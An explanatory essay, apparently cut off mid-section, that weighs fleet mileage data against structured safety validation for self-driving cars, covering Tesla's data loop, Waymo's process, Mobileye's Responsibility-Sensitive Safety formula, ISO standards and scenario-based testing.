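# Can large amounts of deployment data replace structured safety validation? The case of self-driving cars and what it means for AI agents

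## What has to be shown before a self-driving system is called safe

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the driving. The software senses the surroundings through cameras, and in many designs also radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It predicts what other road users will do, then steers, brakes and accelerates. Some of these cars already carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Waymo had opened its robotaxi service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026. Millions of other cars have software that handles steering and speed while the driver watches the road.

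All of these cars generate deployment data, which are records from real use such as miles driven, crashes and moments when a driver took over. Developers disagree about what these records can prove. Some hold that a large enough fleet driving enough miles will both make the software safe and show that it is safe. Others want structured validation, in which a developer states the hazards and plans how to gather evidence about them through analysis, scenario tests and simulation. Developers of AI agents (general-purpose AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages) face a similar choice because they also collect large amounts of usage data.

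Five organizations come up again and again in the dispute:

- Tesla sells cars to the public with a driver-assistance product called Full Self-Driving.
- Waymo, which Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) traces back to a Google project of 2009, runs driverless taxis.
- Mobileye, an Israeli company, supplies driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers and has published a formal model of safe driving.
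- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US federal regulator that investigates vehicle defects and can require recalls.
- The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to test and deploy self-driving cars in that state.

### Who is driving, and where

Engineers and regulators classify driving software on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, maintained by the engineering society SAE International. At Level 2, the software controls steering and speed together, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road the whole time. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the society's public chart, labels Level 2 and below "You are driving", even when the person's feet are off the pedals, and Level 3 and above "You are not driving". A Level 3 car may still need the person to take over. A Level 4 car never does, but it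 works only under limited conditions, as in a local driverless taxi service. A Level 5 car would drive everywhere.

Whether a human is ready to catch a mistake is a cruder distinction, but a more useful one for judging evidence. The software drives supervised miles with such a human present and driverless miles with no human at the controls. Suppose the software fails to notice a parked truck that juts into the lane. An attentive owner would steer around it, but with nobody at the wheel the car will hit it unless the software recovers or brings the car to a safe stop.

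Published totals do not always separate supervised from driverless miles. In December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that it was unclear whether the figure included supervised driving. It probably does, because six weeks earlier Tesla had put its unsupervised total at nearly 2 million, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo's larger total, 270 million miles according to CleanTechnica, is entirely driverless. But Waymo also started with supervised driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) gives a total of more than 20 million miles since 2009, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat.

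A safety claim must also specify where and under what conditions it applies. The operating domain (engineers say "operational design domain") is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system may drive. *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and a feature for one particular neighborhood in good weather. According to Lambert, Tesla's robotaxis ran in six US metropolitan areas in October 2026, mostly in small parts of each city, on low-speed routes and largely off the highways. Owners of Tesla's ordinary cars still had to supervise them. Tesla aimed to lift that requirement in the second quarter of 2027, but only for owners who add their cars to its robotaxi fleet, and only inside the same zones.

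A human supervisor also judges whether conditions are suitable. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a driverless car has to do this itself. It must refuse a trip that would leave the domain, and it must respond safely when a change in conditions, such as sudden fog, puts it outside the domain. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain it has disclosed.

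### Learning from miles and measuring with them

A self-driving fleet can learn from a near miss without anyone knowing whether such near misses happen once in ten thousand miles or once in a million. For example, suppose a cyclist rides out from behind a delivery van, and the car brakes late and stops a foot short. The car uploads the recording, engineers label the cyclist and add the clip to the training data with a few hundred similar ones, and the next version of the software brakes earlier.

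To measure how often a self-driving car has near misses, someone would have to count all of them, including those the car's own software failed to flag, and divide by the miles driven on comparable streets. Those miles are the exposure, the amount of use over which failures could have occurred. The data would also have to come from a single version of the software, or from versions similar enough to pool. Retraining the software on a clip of a near miss makes this harder, because the miles that produced the clip were driven by the version before the fix.

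Engineers can use the same recordings for training, to improve the system, and for validation, to show how safe it is. A collection biased toward hard cases can work very well for training, since engineers want those cases, but the same bias ruins the safety estimate in validation.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a loop in which retraining and safety testing are separate steps. Automated tools select events from the road, label them and feed them into retraining. The new version must then pass simulation, followed by the company's safety framework. A separate AI model, the Critic, looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation, so that the driving software does not evaluate itself. This is Waymo's description of its own process, and the Critic is also Waymo's, but the process does not treat retraining as a safety test.

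Tesla trains on data from customers' cars whose drivers remain legally responsible for the vehicle (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). It also uses deployment data for validation. In July 2026 its head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). This is weak evidence of safety. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) uses a US human crash rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about 0.7 reported crashes over 380,000 miles, so a clean record over that distance would be unremarkable for them too.

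### The kinds of evidence on offer

Companies publish road miles more readily than any other figure, but miles measure only exposure. A mileage total is evidence about safety only when someone also reports the failures, where the cars drove, and who supervised them.

A disengagement is a moment when the software stops driving or the human takes over. It may happen because the system could not handle a situation, or equally because the test driver was nervous. The rules that California adopted in April 2026 emphasize other records. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking.

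Crash counts are the closest measure of the harm that people care about. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which driving software was in use within the preceding 30 seconds. NHTSA's page on the rule, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, lists many warnings about the data. A crash involving a Level 2 car is reportable only if it was fairly serious, for example if an airbag went off or someone went to hospital, and the manufacturer may never hear of it unless the owner calls. Companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drove, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the federal data alone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has urged NHTSA to require standardized mileage reports.

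Simulation tests the driving software on virtual streets. In the simplest form, engineers replay a recorded drive, and the other cars move exactly as they did in the recording, whatever the software does. In closed-loop simulation, the other cars react, so if the software brakes, the virtual car behind has to brake too. Waymo values closed-loop simulation most for rare events, the "long tail" of situations that are each uncommon but together common enough to matter.

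Scenario tests put a system through chosen situations, usually from a catalogue called a scenario library. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a car cutting in, built using 11,701 cut-ins from a public driving dataset. The team graded possible cut-ins by how hard the car would have to brake, compared that with how hard human drivers brake, and took more test cases from the difficult end. The system drove each case three times and failed the case if it collided in any run. Ordinary situations are worth testing too, because over 90 percent of self-driving crashes occur with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behavior beforehand, according to a finding cited in Liu and colleagues' first paper.

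A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can draw on all the other kinds of evidence, and it must include an explanation of what each one supports.

### Two meanings of "safe enough"

Kalra and Paddock separate two questions that public debate tends to treat as one: how safe self-driving cars should be before the public may use them, and how safe they are. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but this definition doesn't settle what risk is reasonable. Zero risk is not a workable requirement, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) warns that regulation based on an absolute notion of safety could keep the technology off the road altogether.

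Under one approach, usually called "positive risk balance", a car is safe enough if it crashes, injures or kills less often per mile than human drivers do. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues against simply using a national fatality rate as the benchmark. A fair comparison needs human figures from the same operating domain. It also has to account for who bears the risk, since a lower total could still put pedestrians in more danger. Comparing the car only with sober drivers would be a harder test.

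The other way is for the developer to list the dangerous things the car might do, such as failing to yield to a fire engine, and show that the remaining risk from each is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the procedure under ISO 21448, a companion standard that covers driving behavior. For each hazardous behavior, the developer picks a benchmark, uses it to set a limit on the remaining risk, and turns that limit into tests with pass and fail criteria.

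A system can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Suppose that human drivers on certain streets have 100 crashes over some distance, one of them with a school bus, and that a driverless fleet has 40 over the same distance, five of them with school buses. The fleet has 60% fewer crashes overall, but it also has a specific defect that endangers children by making crashes with school buses five times as frequent. This defect can't be seen in the overall crash rate.

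In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over, dragging her underneath. Koopman and Widen also count 74 incidents in fire department reports in which robotaxis interfered with the city's emergency responders. Most of these involved no crash, so a crash rate would leave them out. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also looks for a particular defect or a pattern of incidents. Koopman and Widen observe that it has not historically weighed whether a vehicle is safer than human drivers overall. One recall concerned software that its developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

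Conversely, a developer may deal with every hazard on its list and still field a car that crashes more often than human drivers do, because the list was incomplete or because many small risks added up. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up these risks.

This is why Liu and colleagues test for both. Their competency test covers 14 named driving skills. Their second test puts the car in simulated traffic with far more dangerous moments than real traffic, then corrects for the excess to estimate a crash rate. They tried both on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of the 14 skills, and its estimated crash rate was about 3 per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. Autoware is a research platform, so these results don't measure the safety of commercial robotaxis. The system never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk,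 but it collided in 79 percent of trials when the pedestrian crossed elsewhere, a difference that a single crash rate would not show. In simulated traffic, the car also stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault that Liu and colleagues had not known to look for.

### Could miles alone justify removing the human?

All of a company's road miles are supervised until it removes the human driver. Waymo maintains that there is "no substitute" for driverless miles and calls the attempt to improve a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, since that is Tesla's strategy. Taken strictly, the "no substitute" claim also raises a problem for Waymo, because something other than driverless miles had to justify its own first driverless trip. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a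 decision that draws on all of the company's methods and expert judgment, rather than on any single factor.

California applies the same idea in stages. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to carry the public. For ordinary cars, each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles, and the company must also prepare a safety case. Human drivers seldom have a reported crash in 50,000 miles, so that distance is too short to prove a system is safe, though it can expose a bad one.

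Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has taken the opposite approach, saying that the company needed about 10 billion miles of real driving to reach safe unsupervised operation. Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026) reported that the supervised fleet had passed that mark by May 4, 2026, but customers' cars still needed supervision in the autumn. It is also unclear whether 10 billion miles is the amount of data needed to train a system that can drive alone or to show that it can.

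Hardly anyone doubts that miles are useful for training. The disagreement is about whether a record of miles, without any planned evidence, can justify removing the human driver for one version of the software in one operating domain. The record would have to show that the system is safe enough both compared with human drivers on average and on each serious hazard, considered separately.

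## The case for relying on fleet data

Tesla relies on fleet data more than any other large developer. Its supporters argue that roads produce more kinds of trouble than any team of engineers could list, so a developer has to collect examples from a huge number of cars and train on them. They say a rival with a small test fleet and a good simulator can build an impressive demonstration but will get stuck on the rare cases. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*, Paul Beisel, formerly of Apple and the carmaker Rivian, called the hope of catching up that way "deeply naive" and described self-driving as "a scale, data, and iteration problem".

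Tesla also claims that the fleet's record shows the system is safe. On its safety page, Tesla compares its cars under software control with its cars under manual control, and calls the gain in safety "clear and undeniable". The first claim is about using fleet data to train the system, while this one is about using it to validate the system, and arguments for one use often do little to support the other.

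### How the loop works

Andrej Karpathy gave the fullest public accounts of Tesla's data collection in a 2019 presentation to investors and a 2021 conference talk, both while he was leading the company's AI work.

The loop starts with what Tesla calls shadow mode, in which a new network runs in the background while the owner drives, with no control over the car. The network receives the camera images and predicts what will happen or what it would do. In one of Karpathy's examples, it predicts whether a car in the next lane will cut in, and a second or two later that car's movement shows whether the prediction was right. The owner's driving provides a similar check. If the owner brakes hard where the software would have carried on, the moment is probably worth reviewing.

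The cars cannot upload everything they record, so engineers write triggers, which are small rules that run in the car and select moments to send back. Karpathy's team wrote 221 of them for a project that trained the cars to judge distance and speed without radar. One trigger fired when the radar and the cameras disagreed, and another when a vehicle had an object such as a canoe on its roof. Engineers can also search the fleet for examples of a particular problem. An early network detected both a car and a bicycle when a bicycle was mounted on a car's rear rack, so they collected similar images from the fleet and had people label each one as a single car.

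Software can label some clips without human help. Once a car has cut in, the software can go back through the recording and mark the earlier frames as the start of a cut-in. Tesla's current system learns more directly from drivers. Tesla's *Article 39*, its application for European approval of Full Self-Driving (FSD), describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". The driver's steering and braking serve as the label, so Tesla has to choose which drivers to copy.

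Engineers retrain the network on the new clips and put it back into shadow mode to look for remaining mistakes. The radar project went through seven such rounds. Tesla then sends the finished version to customers' cars as a software update. Moments when owners take over from the software can be used in the next round.

Few methods are better than this loop for finding training examples. It is less useful as a safety test, because in shadow mode the car follows the human. If the software would have turned left into a gap, nobody finds out whether the gap was big enough. The loop also tends to miss hazards that neither the driver nor the software noticed, unless another trigger fires.

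### What the mileage thresholds count

In Tesla's 2016 *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk expected worldwide regulatory approval to require "something on the order of 6 billion miles". These miles were for validation, at a stage when the software would already be "far better than the average human driver" but regulators would still need convincing. He later repeated the estimate, again for regulatory approval, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles*.

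Musk gave the second figure in January 2026. "Roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed", he wrote, to achieve safe unsupervised driving, because reality has a "super long tail of complexity" (Teslarati has the full post). He presented the 10 billion miles as a requirement for training, not as an amount of driving that would prove the system safe.

Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) treats the change from 6 to 10 billion miles as a moved goalpost, though strictly the two numbers measure different things. But it is right to complain that Musk had promised unsupervised driving by the end of 2025, when the fleet had driven only about 7 billion miles.

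It is less clear what counts as a mile of training data. Tesla estimates that people manually drive its cars more than 30 billion miles a year in the United States alone. If all those miles counted, Tesla would collect 10 billion every four months. Press reports have instead compared Musk's figure with the miles customers drive with FSD switched on. But most of those miles are uneventful, and the triggers are meant to avoid uploading them. The total is better understood as the distance over which the fleet has searched for useful clips.

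That total has grown quickly. Briefly's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* gives about 6 million miles for 2021, 670 million for 2023 and 4.25 billion for 2025. During the first four months of 2026, the daily rate rose from 14 million miles to about 29 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). In May, Tesla's safety page showed 10.03 billion miles, more than 3.7 billion of them in cities, according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD*. By November, Tesla owners had driven over 27.5 billion kilometers (about 17 billion miles) with "assisted driving", which may include more than FSD, according to a Tesla statement reposted in Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026).

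### What Tesla had released by December 2026

Customers' cars still needed a driver after Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles. Musk had said only that the data was necessary, not that it was sufficient, and Electrek had pointed out in January that Tesla would still need to train on the data, test the result and fix any problems the tests found.

By early December, Tesla was running cars without a human supervisor only in its robotaxi service, and only inside mapped zones. The service had passed a million unsupervised miles by September 3, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 robotaxis. Some were Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals, which were operating in Austin and Dallas and due in Miami on December 10. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every robotaxi still had a safety driver. Lambert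 attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give California the data the state requires from driverless services.

Owners in Europe also had to supervise the software. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that nine EU countries had approved FSD, which had more than 100,000 customers there. On December 3, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan notes that this was a personal forecast, not company guidance.

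Driverless miles therefore make up a tiny part of Tesla's record. Even if all 10 million robotaxi miles it announced in December were driverless, they would be less than a thousandth of the 17 billion.

### Hazards that nobody thought to list

Musk himself uses the long-tail argument to justify the 10 billion figure. He predicted that Nvidia's self-driving engineers would find it "easy to get to 99%" and then very hard to deal with the rest. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that the tail is so long "that most people can't grasp it".

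A larger fleet encounters rare situations sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of strange situation, such as a mattress sliding off a trailer, and that each occurs once in 100 million miles. A car will then encounter one of them about every 10,000 miles. A hundred test cars that each drive 200 miles a day will encounter two a day between them, but will take nearly 14 years, on average, to encounter any particular kind. A fleet that drives 29 million miles a day will encounter each kind about twice a week. Engineers can also simulate strange situations, but only those that somebody has thought of.

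This is a strong argument for using fleet data in training. The data also helps with one part of validation, since it can reveal hazards missing from the engineers' list. But an encounter with a hazard does not show how reliably the software handles it.

The argument also weakens the case for treating a mileage total as proof. Suppose there are another 10,000 kinds of situation, each occurring on average once in 10 billion miles. After 10 billion miles, the fleet would still not have encountered about 3,700 of them. Together, those 3,700 would occur about once every 2.7 million miles, or roughly ten times a day across the fleet.

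Tesla's supporters can fairly argue that the software doesn't need an example of every situation, because a good driver copes with situations they have never seen, and a well-trained network may too. Electrek accepts this but argues that the difficulty is knowing when the system has become that competent, and a count of miles doesn't show that.

### A network with no parts to inspect

Older driving software has separate parts. One detects pedestrians, another predicts where they will walk, and a third plans the car's path, partly using rules that engineers wrote by hand. Testers can test each part separately, for example by measuring how often the first one misses a pedestrian at night. An end-to-end network is a single system that learns to drive from camera images. It has internal stages, but engineers didn't design any of them specifically to yield to pedestrians, so there is no separate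 part to test for that behavior.

Tesla makes a version of this argument to European regulators. It describes the network's choice of path as "a continuous probabilistic optimization" and considers this incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Tesla therefore asked for five exemptions from the UN rules on driver assistance. One would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic, and another would let it corner harder than the rules allow. Tesla offered evidence about how the cars drive in place of strict compliance.

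Of the four arguments, this one bears most directly on validation. If nobody can check the parts, someone has to judge the whole car by its behavior. A large fleet also eases the problem of changing software versions. At 29 million miles a day, the fleet drives a billion miles in about five weeks. If most cars ran the same version for that long, Tesla could measure the rate of quite rare events for that version alone, which no test fleet could do.

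But engineers can also judge a whole car in planned tests. Besides fleet records, Tesla's application includes more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test was one encounter with a feature such as a traffic light, a crosswalk or a roundabout. The cars passed more than 99 percent of the tests, with no safety-critical events. The pass rate was slightly lower at roundabouts, at 98.9 percent over 6,974 tests. Tesla's engineers also drove 793,000 miles with the system in eight European countries and reported no collisions due to the system's performance.

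Tesla, the company with the most fleet data, added the fixed routes as structured validation to cover a gap in that data. Its fleet comparisons separate highways from city streets, but they don't control for weather, time of day, heavy traffic or the difficulty of the particular stretch. Owners may switch the software on when the driving is easy. Tesla acknowledges this, describes the results as "observational associations" and says the fixed routes partly address the problem.

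Tesla tells regulators that they should not evaluate FSD on its maneuvers alone, because its safety also depends on driver monitoring, driver education and the driver's ability to take over. That is reasonable for a supervised product, but it means the good results in the fleet data come from the software and the driver together, so we can't assume that a car with nobody at the wheel would do as well.

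### Does more data make a better driver?

Supporters of the fleet approach expect performance to keep improving as data accumulates. In January 2025 Musk wrote "This is what exponential improvement looks like" when he shared figures that owners had submitted to an independent website. In those figures, highway miles per critical intervention rose from 85 to 724 between two generations of the software released no more than about six months apart.

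*Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing* (Hetzner, 2025) examines the same figures more closely. The number for cities rose only from 21 to 40. Part of the highway gain coincided with Tesla's switch from hand-written rules to an end-to-end network for highway driving, and the improvement after that switch was much more linear. The newer software also ran only on cars with a newer computer. Data, software design and hardware changed around the same time, so the comparison can't show how much the data contributed. The figures came from volunteers because Tesla had not released its own.

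More data very likely helped. A network that learns by imitation needs examples, and Electrek, which is often harsh about Tesla's promises, accepts that collecting data on this scale is valuable for training and that FSD had improved significantly within a year. But each additional mile probably helps less, because the network will learn very little from another thousand hours of empty highway.

The argument supports using fleet data only for training. A rising score shows that a system is improving, but the system can improve several times over and still not be ready to drive alone. An increase from 21 to 40 city miles between critical interventions is nearly a twofold improvement, but a car that needs a critical intervention every 40 miles needs them too often to drive unsupervised.

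### The cost of waiting

The moral argument for early release is that people die while developers wait for a better car. In the 2016 plan, which CleanTechnica (2016) reprinted, Musk wrote that it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay partial autonomy for fear of bad press or legal liability, because when people used it correctly it was already significantly safer than a person driving alone. Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, made a similar point about waiting for perfection that year, asking, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" (quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*).

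Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the policy institute RAND, tried to answer that question in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Nobody knew how quickly people would adopt the cars or how quickly the cars would improve, so Kalra and Groves modeled 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

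In the short term, early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions, and in the long term it did so in every combination explored. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

Gains like these can come mostly from cars improving after deployment, as a rough calculation shows. About 35,000 people died on US roads in 2015. At that rate, if self-driving cars took over a tenth of all driving for ten years, they would replace human driving that would have caused about 35,000 deaths. Cars that were 10 percent safer than human drivers and never improved would save 3,500 of those lives. If the cars instead improved on the road and averaged 40 percent safer over the decade, they would save 14,000. RAND likewise attributes the gain to putting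 cars on the road sooner, "allowing them to improve quicker". This supports using fleet data for training, assuming that a deployed fleet learns faster than one in testing.

The argument does not show that any particular car has reached the 10 percent mark. In the same example, cars that are 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers, and don't improve, cause 3,500 additional deaths, and a developer who hasn't measured carefully may not know which kind it has. A lower bar is also harder to verify, because detecting a 10 percent difference takes far more driving than detecting a 75 percent one. Kalra and Paddock had already calculated that test driving alone could not realistically provide that much evidence before release.

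## The case for formal models and scenario libraries

Kalra and Paddock's calculation means a developer needs other evidence of safety, because it has to decide whether to release a car before it can measure the car's safety on the road. Many safety engineers would get that evidence from design. They would define safe driving in advance, build the car to meet that definition, and test it against a catalogue of dangerous situations. A developer that waits for crash statistics instead will discover defects only after people have been hurt.

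Mobileye has made the best-known version of this argument. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls attempts to guarantee safety through mileage "naive at best". It puts the human fatality rate at one per million hours of driving and assumes that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one death per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Even a clean record over that distance would prove little, because a car that killed someone once per billion hours on average would still have a better than one in three chance of getting through a billion hours without a death. And if engineers changed a single line of the planning code, they would have to start counting again, because the change might have introduced a new failure.

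Driving thirty billion miles looks less impossible now than it did in 2017. At their spring 2026 pace, Tesla's customers would drive that far in under three years, though with humans supervising and over many software versions. The number also assumes a target of being a thousand times safer than human drivers. Matching human drivers takes about 30 million miles by the same arithmetic, and Waymo has driven nine times that with nobody at the wheel. The point about software changes remains more convincing, since developers never stop changing the software.

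### A rule for following distance

Mobileye's alternative is a set of mathematical rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalizes the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. No car can avoid every crash, because a car boxed in on a highway can't stop other cars from swerving into it. The goal of RSS is therefore a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

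The model starts from five rules that any driving instructor would recognize. Don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. Each one becomes mathematics. For the first, the smallest safe gap between two cars traveling in the same direction is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

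where

- $d_{\min}$ is the gap from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car;
- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- $\rho$ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake;
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that delay;
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the weakest braking the rear car will apply afterwards;
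- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car;
- $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 meters per second (67 mph). The rear car responds in half a second, might accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The front car is assumed to brake at no more than 8 m/s². The formula gives 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3, or about 39 meters. That is 1.3 seconds of driving, a fairly ordinary highway gap. If a wet road reduces the rear car's guaranteed braking to 4 m/s², the required gap doubles to 79 meters.

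When the gap shrinks below this distance, the situation is dangerous under RSS, and the rear car must make a "proper response". It must keep its acceleration within the limit during the response time, then brake at 6 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof is by induction, starting from a moment when the gap is safe. There is no collision while the gap stays safe. If it becomes unsafe, the rear car responds, and the formula ensures that the gap at that instant is just large enough for the response to succeed, however the front car brakes within its limit. The rear car ends up either at a safe distance or stopped, and the argument repeats from there. In traffic, the car applies this rule to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit.

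Outside researchers have since checked parts of the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the same-direction rule. Software could in principle have finished the proof automatically, but that would have taken too long, so the researchers split the problem into smaller lemmas. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the method to intersections.

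*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies a case that the original formula misses. The derivation assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car, so that the two are closest either at the start or once both have stopped. But suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² is doing 30 m/s behind a truck that can brake at only 4 m/s² and is doing 20 m/s. Ignoring any acceleration during a half-second response, the formula requires a gap of 21.3 meters, but the car needs 23.5 meters to avoid hitting the truck while both are still moving. The paper adds a term for such cases.

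### What the proof guarantees

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees that a car will not cause a crash if it perceives its surroundings correctly, its brakes and computers work, and other road users stay within the assumed limits. If all road users followed the rules, there would be no crashes. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is mainly a way to break safety down into conditions that someone can check, rather than a method of driving.

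The rules apply however the driving software works, so a developer can wrap them around a neural network. The network proposes maneuvers, and a much simpler program blocks any that break a rule. Koopman and colleagues point out that such a safety envelope could protect people even when nobody has fully validated the rest of the system. This partly answers Tesla's argument that an end-to-end network has no parts to test. But the checking program needs the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, so the developer still has to build and test a perception system that supplies them.

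The guarantee also depends on how RSS defines "cause." Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. Most people would probably agree, but many drivers still slow down when they see a child fidgeting at the curb. A fleet that didn't slow down could cause no crashes by the RSS definition and still hit more pedestrians than human drivers do. The fleet's crash rate could reveal this difference, which the proof does not measure.

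Mobileye now requires both a failure rate at least as good as that of human drivers and the elimination of unreasonable risks (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*). It also requires the developer to be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risks.

### Known and unknown dangers

A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it has malfunctioned. Its camera may be unable to pick out a white trailer against a bright sky, or its designers may never have specified what it should do at a flooded underpass. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers these other weaknesses under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

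ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are safe for the system and whether anybody knows about them:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers have tested the car behind another car in daylight, and it copes. | Engineers know that low sun hides the lane markings from the camera. |
| **Unknown** | The car would cope with a loose horse, but nobody has checked. | The car fails to recognize a person carrying a sheet of plywood, and nobody has found out. |

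Developers move situations around this table by searching for unknown dangers. When they find one, they fix the system or exclude the situation from its operating domain. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the standards association ASAM, developers have to prove that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and show that it is unlikely enough to encounter an unknown, unsafe one.

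A formal model helps most with the first part. Koopman and colleagues suggest that RSS can enlarge the set of known safe situations, since one proof covers every combination of speeds and gaps within its limits, including untested ones. The second part is a claim about probability, which a developer can't establish without data from real roads.

### From a sentence to a test

To test known situations, engineers need to describe them precisely. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* (2018) describes PEGASUS, a German project that brought together carmakers, suppliers, certification bodies and research institutes to agree on common methods. PEGASUS used three levels of description, which *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) defines.

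A **functional scenario** describes a driving situation in ordinary language. For example, a self-driving car follows another car on a highway. The car in front swerves into the next lane to avoid a stationary vehicle, which the self-driving car could not see until then.

A **logical scenario** replaces the verbal description with parameters and their ranges. Both cars travel at 20 to 36 m/s, the gap between them is 20 to 80 meters, and the front car leaves the lane 15 to 100 meters before the stationary vehicle. Recorded traffic can supply the ranges and show which values are common.

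A **concrete scenario** picks one value from each range, such as 30 m/s, 39 meters and 30 meters. Engineers then add the behavior they expect from the car, which makes the scenario a test the car can pass or fail.

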